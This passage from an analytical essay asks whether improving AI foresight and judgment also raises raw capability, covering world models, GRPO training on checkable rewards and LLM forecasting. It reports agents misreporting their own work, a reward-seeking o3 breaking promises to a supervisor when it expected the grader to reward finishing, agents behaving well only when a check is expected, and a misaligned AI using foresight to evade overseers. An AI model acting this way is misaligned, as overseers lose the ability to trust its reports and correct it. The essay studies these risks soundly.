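All four proposals depend on better predictions of consequences, whether by an adviser, an agent, a guardrail or the engineer who decides which services need a gate. If skeptics are right that better foresight is simply more capability, a project to advance foresight first would mostly advance raw capability.

### One predictor for every goal

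An agent plans by predicting the results of each available action and picking the action whose results it prefers. Its preferences can change while its predictions stay the same. Suppose an agent can run one of three commands. Finishing the job is worth 10, and destroying the company's data does harm of 100. The last three columns give each command's score, which is its expected value minus the weight *w* times its expected harm.

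| Command | Finishes the job | Destroys the data | Careful (*w* = 1) | Indifferent (*w* = 0) | Saboteur (*w* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | −1 | 9 | 19 |
| B | 80% | 0.1% | 7.9 | 8 | 8.1 |
| C | 10% | 95% | −94 | 1 | 96 |

The careful agent runs B, the indifferent one runs A and the saboteur runs C, but all three use the same two columns of probabilities. The saboteur needs accurate probabilities as much as the careful agent does. If it wrongly put C's chance of destroying the data at 1%, it would score C at 2 and run A instead, which does about a tenth of C's expected damage.

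In a language model, the predictor and the planner may be the same network. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains one set of parameters both to predict the result of an action and to choose the next action. A developer who uses this method has no separate predictor to withhold from the planner.

### Small gains over long plans

Slightly better predictions can make long plans much more likely to work. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and fails if the agent mispredicts any of them. If errors are independent and the agent predicts each step with 95% accuracy, the plan's chance of holding is

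$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

Better foresight lets an agent carry out longer plans. If one wrong prediction ruins a plan and errors are independent, an agent that predicts each step with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of completing a 20-step plan. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%, and the longest plan with at least an even chance of success grows from 13 steps to 68. A developer who improved predictions only to prevent accidents would also have built an agent that could carry out plans about five times as long.

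The calculation overstates the gain if errors cluster. In the extreme case, an agent either understands the whole system or gets every step wrong, so a plan of any length succeeds as often as a single step does, 95% or 99% of the time.

It also assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong forecast affects success only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct. The system in the paper stores the outcomes of earlier actions and uses them to make predictions. When the researchers repeatedly cleared this memory in a simulated science laboratory, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 52% to 21%. In a similar test of planning, task success fell by only about one percentage point, partly because the agent had five attempts at each task and kept its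 memory between them.

If an agent notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, the same improvement in accuracy raises a 20-step plan's chance of success from 82% to 96%, instead of from 36% to 82%. Trial and error can therefore replace some foresight when steps are reversible, but not when a mistake is permanent, so better foresight may do more to prevent irreversible damage than to help with ordinary tasks. This counts against the skeptics' view, although an agent with harmful goals also needs foresight to get its irreversible steps right.

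### What a capable agent must already know

A mathematical result supports the skeptics' view that foresight and capability go together. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment.

Their theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Each of its goals is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent.

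Someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The error of the estimate *P̂* has a limit:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose someone wants to know how often a door opens when a robot pushes it. They give the robot the goal of predicting, with its first move, whether the door will open more than 30 times in 100 pushes or at most 30. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. By repeating the bet with other numbers and seeing where the robot switches, they can estimate the probability that the door opens.

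If an agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible one on goals with up to 101 subgoals, its estimate of the probability of a 50% event is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. With 1,001 subgoals, the maximum error falls to 2.4 points. Agents that can achieve goals with more subgoals must therefore contain more accurate predictions. Richens and colleagues add that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective. Skeptics can combine these two points to argue that foresight is both a requirement for capability and a source of it.

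The theorem also seems to apply beyond its strict assumptions. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the formula guaranteed nothing about these agents. The researchers could still recover fairly accurate world models from agents that did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds that agents can't fully see, as long as the agents are more than half as successful as the best possible agent. But the goals in this version still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

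The theorem is much weaker for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the limit on the first agent's error is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. The agent may therefore not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some unlikely results of their actions. A reckless agent could be like this, completing almost every task without knowing that its actions destroy a database one time in a thousand.

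The theorem leaves two other gaps. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent needs no world model if it aims only at the immediate result of its next action. An agent that does contain a world model may not use it to plan, let alone to avoid harm. The theorem therefore supports the claim that capable agents must have considerable foresight, but it does not show that they have the part of foresight that prevents accidents.

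### Lookahead and task success

Experiments with language models also suggest that foresight adds capability. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced WebDreamer, an early web agent with lookahead. It follows a pattern that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls "propose–simulate–score". The agent proposes several actions, a language model predicts how the web page would change after each, and the agent takes the action with the best predicted result. With GPT-4o making the predictions, success rose from 17.6% to 23.6% on one set of web tasks, from 26% to 37% on another and from 20.2% to 25% on a third.

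Gu and colleagues chose lookahead partly because many actions on websites, such as placing an order, are irreversible. But the score WebDreamer used to choose between actions measured only progress toward the task. A result earned 1 if it completed the task, 0.5 if it was on track and 0 if it was wrong. WebDreamer could have used the same predictions to avoid harm only if its designers had included harm in the score.

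*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) is stronger evidence for the skeptics, because its training never rewarded the model for completing a task. The model predicted what would happen after an action, such as which objects it would find on a table, and earned a reward if the prediction was close enough in meaning to the real result. Its success rate still rose from 13.0% to 32.6% on simulated household tasks and from 31.9% to 38.8% on simulated customer service. When the model was trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting, it reached 15.1% and 32.2%, so learning to predict accounted for most of the gain.

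Developers have noticed the commercial value of foresight. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team on models that simulate software environments, cites the theorem by Richens and colleagues as a reason to build world models. Prediction training improved the team's agent by 9 to 11 points on three benchmarks outside the areas it had trained on.

Better predictions don't always help. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment where they could try actions without consequences. On four kinds of games, navigation and robot tasks, most models did worse on average with the copy, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some agents hardly used it, and others misinterpreted what they saw. An agent apparently also has to learn when to look ahead and how to use what it learns.

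The gains can also be narrow. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the score of the model trained on household tasks fell from 19.2% to 16.5% on a test of programming problems, and the customer service model's score didn't change. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the skeptics' claim. Learning to predict an environment usually makes an agent better at working in it, and sometimes in others, but it doesn't improve every ability.

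### Other people's goals

If a predictor is useful for any goal, it will also be useful to people and AI systems with harmful goals. Better strategic prediction, like metacognitive skills, would help a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) evade its overseers.

For military planners, the effect of better foresight depends on who has the forecast. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. One country is considering an attack and thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 60 from a war. The defender puts the attacker's chance at 30% and expects to gain 50. Together they expect 110, so no division of the territory can give both as much as they expect from war. If they both trusted a forecast that gave the attacker a 60% chance, they would expect 40 and 20, and many divisions would suit both better than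 war. But if only the attacker has a good forecaster, it can use the forecasts to find the best time and place to strike.

AI developers could use foresight to choose their experiments. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a year with a 5% success rate makes 50 advances. If a forecaster helps it pick experiments with a 10% success rate, it makes 100 advances with the same computing power. The forecaster might also be able to predict that one of those advances will cause accidents. But the laboratory has a daily reason to ask which experiments will work, and far less reason to ask what might go wrong afterwards.

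### Judgment may arrive anyway

Another objection is that improving foresight takes no special effort. Companies will do it anyway because customers want agents that can finish long tasks, and general-purpose models already have a good deal of foresight. In *From Word to World* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted what would happen next in a simulated science laboratory with 73% accuracy after only three examples. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s test of predicting how websites, apps and other software respond to an agent, GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, close to the 58.7 scored by the team's best specialized model.

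Stronger models may also gain less from extra help. Zhang and colleagues built a memory system that raised a weaker model's task success in all four comparisons. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, success rose in two and fell in two, and none of these differences was clear. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could already infer many consequences by itself.

But general progress doesn't always improve foresight. In the *Qwen-AgentWorld* test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, slightly below the older Opus 4.6 at 57.8. Special training raised the score of one of the team's smaller models from 47.7 to 56.4. *From Word to World* found that the general models it tested stayed at around 55% accuracy on an open-ended shopping site, even when given examples, and concluded that reliable prediction requires training on how an environment behaves.

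Opus 4.6 was also the model behind the PocketOS accident. It had the second-highest average accuracy of the five leading general models in the test, so it was good at predicting how software responds to ordinary actions. Average accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an agent will foresee, or act on, the one result that causes serious damage.

Agents also learn slowly about rare disasters from ordinary experience. A simulator can produce them on demand, including accidents that nobody could safely stage on a real system. The Qwen Team used its simulator to train an agent on deliberately introduced problems, such as intermittent errors and partly failed operations. Success on one benchmark of multi-step tool use rose from 21.5% to 33.8%, compared with 24.6% after simulation without these problems. Special effort can evidently teach agents things they would otherwise learn slowly, although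 here it also helped them complete more tasks, as the skeptics would predict.

### Replies to the skeptics

Supporters can accept that foresight adds capability and still argue that relative speed is what matters. In the earlier case, a dangerous skill is three years away and the judgment to use it safely is four. If work on foresight speeds up the skill by 10% and judgment by 50%, judgment arrives after 2.67 years, slightly before the skill at 2.73. If the work speeds up both by 50%, the skill arrives after two years and judgment eight months later, so the world is still exposed and has had less time to prepare. Judgment arrives first only if the work speeds it up by a factor more than a third larger than the factor for the skill. This reply requires judgment to be at least partly separable from raw capability. So does the reply that special effort is worthwhile because it brings judgment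 forward, since that effort might bring the dangerous skill forward just as much.

Another reply is that predicting harm may be a small part of foresight. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model needs to capture only the properties of the environment relevant to its purpose. A harm predictor at PocketOS would have needed to know what the storage held and whether anyone could restore it, but not how to solve the credential problem. Predicting harm is also easier than planning, because a harm predictor can judge one proposed action at a time, while an agent that chooses among 10 options at each of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans to consider.

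Skeptics can answer that a narrow predictor may not stay narrow. When the Qwen Team rewarded a model only for predicting the results of terminal commands, its predictions also improved by 5 to 12 points in three other areas, including web search. Someone could also misuse a harm predictor by submitting many actions and carrying out the one it rates most harmful, as the saboteur did with command C. Some harms, such as the effects of releasing a new model, depend on so much of the world that predicting them may require very broad foresight. The argument for a narrow predictor therefore also holds only if judgment is separable, because developers would have to improve harm prediction without improving planning nearly as much.

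The theorem suggests a reply that doesn't depend on training the two separately. If capable agents already contain world models, developers could extract those models and use them to check the agents' plans. This might add little capability, since the agents have the knowledge anyway. Richens and colleagues propose this as a way to make agents safer, and note that the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. So far they have extracted models only in their 20-state world. An extracted model could also lack rare events that the agent never learned, in which case checking plans against it would miss the agent's worst mistakes.

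Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools at the research organization QURI, has another reply that doesn't require foresight to be separable from capability. He argues that people who build these tools for altruistic reasons should use them to predict whether further improvements would do more harm than good, and stop if so. Better tools would also give better warnings, which would limit the damage. Gooen also doubts that AI companies would use better forecasts to build AI faster without also learning to build it more safely, partly because safety would benefit them too.

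For this to work, the warning has to come before the harmful improvement, because nobody can take back a method once it is public. It might come too late, since the long-term effects of a new forecasting method are the sort of question that forecasters find hardest. The warning also has to reach someone willing to stop. Gooen's argument is about altruistic developers, but if they stop while companies that can leave most of the harm to others continue, the developers least concerned about the harm will build the next generation of tools.

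## Why training on checkable answers favors narrow skills

Developers who want to put judgment first need a way to train it, but one of their main training methods suits other skills much better. In the lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three ways to make a model more useful after it has learned to predict text. Developers can give it good examples to imitate, train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. A verifiable reward is a training signal from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or an answer matches the known correct one.

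### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a model is learning to repair software. The developer gives it a program with a bug and has it make eight separate attempts. A test runs each repaired program and awards 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Two attempts pass. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The score *A* of an attempt is its reward *r* minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary:

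$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each pass scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the scores. The developer repeats this with thousands of other bugs. Nobody has to know how to fix the bugs, as long as a test can show whether the program works.

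Suppose one of the two passing attempts also deleted a colleague's files. The test only runs the program, so this attempt still scores +1.73. That score applies to everything the model did during the attempt, including the deletion. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate this kind of mistake with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter.

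One bad attempt doesn't determine what the model learns, because failed attempts push the other way. The overall push on a habit is the sum of the scores of all the attempts that show it. If one pass and one failure deleted files, the sum is 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15, and deletion becomes more common. If one pass and three failures deleted them, the sum is zero, because deletion was equally common among passes and failures.

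*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small GRPO simulation. Rewards depended only on an action's hidden quality, and the researchers varied the correlation between that quality and an unrewarded trait. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. Reckless shortcuts should therefore spread when they help a model pass a check, such as when deleting a file also removes an error message.

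Training can discourage careful habits for the same reason. Suppose the model reads the documentation first in four of its eight attempts, which leaves less time for the repair, and only one of the four passes. Three of the four hasty attempts pass. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each pass scores +1 and each failure −1. The careful attempts total −2 and the hasty ones +2, so training discourages reading the documentation. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related result, in which training can discourage a correct strategy because it is hard and specific to one field, and make the model rely on easier ones.

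### Why judgment is hard to check

A decision about which permissions to give an agent may look fine for a year before it causes an accident, so early ratings are a poor substitute for the outcome. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews studies of models from 2024 and 2025 in which judges rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, that advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. A developer who had used the initial ratings as a reward would have trained the model on a misleading signal.

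Luck also makes it hard to tell good decisions from bad ones without many similar cases. If one policy turns out well 70% of the time and another 60%, a developer needs about 350 outcomes of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software tests can produce those 700 results in a morning, but no government signs 700 comparable treaties. With only a few cases, training may penalize a sound decision that ended badly and reward a reckless one that ended well.

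Rare harms are especially easy to miss. In the earlier example of a quick fix with a 5% chance of damage, a group of eight quick fixes would cause no damage 66% of the time, so even a test that looked for damage would usually find none. If an action causes damage once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will include a damaging one.

Some decisions have no agreed answer. Suppose a hospital's researchers want to release a dataset and its patients want to keep it private. A developer training a model on this case has to decide whose ratings count. If the developer averages the ratings and the two sides are evenly split, every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the case. If the developer picks a side, the model learns that side's values, which may be reasonable but isn't the same as learning to weigh a conflict.

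Developers can add checks for harms such as deleted files, but only for those they have thought of. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) makes a formal version of this argument. If only task success determines which agents get copied in a test environment, selection favors the agent that always puts the task first, whatever objectives its designers gave it. Among people who sometimes reward good conduct instead, that agent's lineage dies out the first time conduct determines which agents get copied. Training could imitate this by sometimes selecting agents for their conduct instead, though someone would still have to recognize good conduct.

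The choice of practice tasks can add to the imbalance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) lists the 147 environments used in one training run, with about 2.2 million tasks. Software and IT supplied 32.7% of the environments and professional services 5.4%. These categories describe industries, so they only roughly indicate how much judgment the tasks required. Environments were also selected according to how quickly the model's performance on them was changing. Under this rule, an important task would get little practice if progress on it was slow.

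### Signs that the skills are drawing apart

A commenter on Forethought's *AI impacts on epistemics* thinks AI is speeding up fields with fast, easy feedback, such as mathematics and coding, while doing little for philosophy, long-range strategy or even economics. The commenter says AI still can't give a trustworthy opinion on whether the conclusions of a paper from an unfamiliar field are reasonable, and has seen hardly any improvement in this. The commenter also counts manipulating people, for example through flattery, among the skills that are improving quickly. This is broadly what one would expect from Finnveden's distinction between building and understanding.

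Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar judgment in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organization. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

All three had already helped to test AI on open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

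Poor judgment explains much of the failure. The agents proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. AI reviews had pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and in dozens of rounds none recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction, failing to recognize that the feedback called for a new approach. A second test, using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, reproduced nearly all of these faults.

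Larger tests in other sciences found something similar. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories, who supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Misreporting its own work is a serious weakness in an agent that has to know its limits. This also happens in more routine work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a test in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

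Other results don't fit a simple split between checkable and open-ended work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. An automatic check can measure such gains, so a good check may not be enough when a task requires invention. Coding results are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

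The evidence for a gap is fairly good, at least for research, but the evidence that it is growing is much weaker, because none of these tests measured both kinds of work across several generations of models. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since then. And how well an agent judges experiments only partly indicates whether it will foresee an accident.

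### Learning to please the grader

Adding more checks may teach a model about the checks themselves. A *reward-seeking* model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model puts its grader's preferences ahead of its user's. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents stating, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so if each copy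 used the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader first.

The researchers did this at four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew over training. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was strong on two of the four main tests, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

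In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version could keep its word, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A reckless agent's caution could likewise come to depend on whether it expects to be rewarded for it. The agent might protect files when it expected a check for deletions and delete them when it didn't. Adding the check would then improve its test results much more than its behavior at work.

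Training a model on a wider variety of tasks could make reward-seeking worse, even though developers might hope it would prevent narrow skills. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. In that model, sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it is very rare at the start.

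A simplified calculation shows how training in many environments can favor a general habit over narrow skills. Suppose a model has a useful skill for each environment and a reward-seeking habit that works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times weaker than each skill. Each round of training makes whatever works in that environment 1.1 times as strong. After 100 rounds in one environment, both have grown equally, so the skill is still 1,000 times stronger. If the developer spreads the 100 rounds evenly over 10 environments, each skill gets only 10 rounds and becomes 2.6 times as strong. The habit grows in all 100 rounds and becomes about 13,800 times as strong as it was, which makes it about five times as strong as each skill.

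Varied training can also strengthen good habits. Checking what a command does before running it is useful in almost any computer system, so varied training should reinforce that habit, provided the habit helps the model earn rewards.

Reward-seeking may also be less general than the o3 results suggest. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute Højmark and colleagues, but it is some evidence that such training need not produce reward-seeking.

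### What could close the gap

Skills do spread beyond the tasks that developers reward. For example, the Qwen Team's training on terminal commands also improved predictions about web search. But researchers could score those predictions automatically too, so the result is weak evidence about decisions that nobody can check. A rejected paper by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested is more encouraging in one respect, because it earned 3 out of 4 for originality. Another reader of the Forethought article answered the pessimistic comment by saying that models are behind on metacognition but improving, and that developers have several ways to help them catch up.

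Developers can also reward work that has no single correct answer by having a grader, often another model, judge it against written criteria. Welleck's scientists made their assessments more manageable this way. In the LessWrong discussion *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one commenter suggests rewarding a good outcome only when the model reached it by acceptable means, and another suggests scoring the model's whole chain of reasoning against a written constitution. In the example of the eight repairs, if the grader gave no reward to the repair that deleted files, that repair's score would fall from +1.73 to −0.38, and the score of the one clean pass would rise to +2.65.

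Such a grader has to check what the agents did. A grader that read only the papers in Welleck's test could easily have rewarded agents for experiments they never ran. Experts also have to spend time writing the criteria, and a reward-seeking model would learn what the grader rewards, which may differ from what the experts meant.

Some evidence suggests that rewarding good conduct can have broad effects. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate an OpenAI experiment that rewarded models in realistic situations for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. After 100 training steps, a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, improved in subjects left out of the training and on separate alignment tests. The results were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

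To find out whether the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is closing, researchers would have to give several generations of models tasks of both kinds that take human experts about equally long. Reviewers who didn't know which model had done the work could judge the open-ended tasks by criteria fixed in advance. The researchers would also need to choose a scale beforehand, because the result can depend on it. If success rose from 90% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 15% on open-ended ones, the gap would stay at 80 percentage points, but the odds of success would grow by a factor of 2.1 on the checkable tasks and only 1.6 on the open-ended ones. If open-ended work improved faster on both scales, the gap would clearly be closing.

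The most useful test of recklessness in agents would measure damage that no check in training had looked for. Researchers could give successive models, all trained mainly on checkable tasks, jobs that they could finish sooner by harming something unrelated. If the damage fell about as quickly as the number of failed jobs, judgment would be keeping up with raw capability without special training.

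## Whether forecasting and judgment can be trained separately

Forecasting is probably the best test of whether developers can improve judgment without improving everything else equally. When a model answers a question about an election or a ceasefire, nobody knows the outcome yet, so the model has to weigh incomplete evidence and recognize how much it doesn't know. A few weeks later the outcome is known, and the forecast can be scored automatically. If developers can't improve forecasting separately, they are unlikely to manage it with decisions that nobody can score. If they can, they will still have improved only part of judgment, because a model that forecasts very well may give no weight to harm.

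### A score that rewards honesty

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, this is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected penalty for saying *p* is

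$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For an event with a 70% chance, saying 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% raises it to 0.25, the same as saying 50%. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't encourage accurate probabilities, because a model that answers "yes" will be right 70% of the time whether it claims to be 71% sure or certain.

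The Brier score is much less useful for rare accidents. The overconfident agent in the first section estimated a 5% risk at 0.1%, a mistake that raises its expected penalty by only 5%, from 0.0475 to 0.0499. The *logarithmic score*, another proper rule, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under that rule, the same mistake raises the expected penalty by about three quarters. Training only on Brier scores therefore does little to teach a model the difference between a small risk and a negligible one.

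### Practicing on events that have already happened

Training a forecaster requires many questions whose answers are available to the developer but not to the model. Developers can take questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, or generate them automatically from daily news, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) does. They then choose a model whose training data ends before the events, so that it can't answer from memory. Developers can also use questions about future events and wait for the outcomes, which is slower. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents this way for eight consecutive days, and their accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved.

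A model with old training data needs recent news, but a search engine may also return articles published after the forecast date. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Alphabet's stock would reach $190 by December 2024. An ordinary search for analysis of the stock could return an article that reports the answer. After checking 502 search records by hand, they estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked information from after the forecast date.

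Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, sends several agents to search the news independently, and each returns a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and produces a single forecast. A statistical correction then moves this forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

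| Forecaster | Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions | Brier score on 1,610 harder market questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.126 |
| OpenAI's o3 without the system | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 | Not tested |
| General public | 0.145 | Not tested |
| Prediction market price | Not tested | 0.111 |

On ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, the AIA Forecaster matched superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, it did so only on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that a live trial covered just 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market price.

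Much of the improvement came from search. On ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, with the market prices hidden, search lowered the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.085. Better search would also help an agent with many other tasks, so this gain is not specific to forecasting.

The correction for hedging is much easier to separate from general ability, because it is only arithmetic. A simple version changes each forecast *p* to

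$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With *a* = 2, a forecast of 80% becomes 94%. The model has learned nothing, so the correction can't make it better at coding or biology. But the same formula turns a 5% risk of an accident into 0.3%, which is an improvement if the model exaggerates small risks but dangerous if the original 5% was right. A developer who chose *a* to suit elections and economic data could therefore suppress sound warnings about accidents.

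### Training the model itself

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025, on 1,028 later events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast most events on several dates. On each date, it could search and read articles published by then and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible outcome. Its reward was the negative of its Brier score, with penalties for badly formatted answers.

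On 230 new events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the accuracy of its top choice from 41.6% to 50.5%. The Brier scores look high because this version adds up the errors for all possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771.

The researchers then tested whether training had made the model better at finding evidence or at interpreting it. They collected the articles the model found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set without searching further. Forecasts based on the articles found after training scored 0.011 to 0.016 better than those based on the articles found before. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is closer to judgment than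 finding articles. The trained model did better by 0.035 even with no articles, so it had also learned to give more sensible probabilities by default.

One detail of the training algorithm had a large effect on calibration. Ye and colleagues proved that GRPO's division by the spread of scores in a group can move the probability a model learns to state away from the true one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around two thirds. Their Brier scores vary about twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division gives those cases half as much weight. Training then pushes the model toward

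$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3/2} \approx 82\%$$

Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division. The models picked the right outcome about equally often, but those trained with the division became overconfident and had significantly worse Brier scores. Developers can therefore change a model's calibration without changing its accuracy much. Earlier training on outcomes had a similar problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, but that forecasts could drift toward 0% and 100% if it went on too long.

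**Adding calibration to other training.** Developers can also reward honest confidence on questions that already have answers, such as mathematics problems. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a Brier term to a reward for correctness improves both accuracy and calibration. In a simple version, the model gives an answer and its confidence *p*, and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

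$$R = c - (p-c)^2$$

If the answer has a chance *q* of being correct and the model states confidence *p*, the expected reward is *q*² − (*p* − *q*)². The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence, and it gets more reward if it also finds better answers. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stated with 70% confidence, gets 0.49 on average. Without the correctness term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and claiming 0% confidence. The term prevents this, but it makes the reward depend on raw capability as well as calibration.

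### The best systems against the best people

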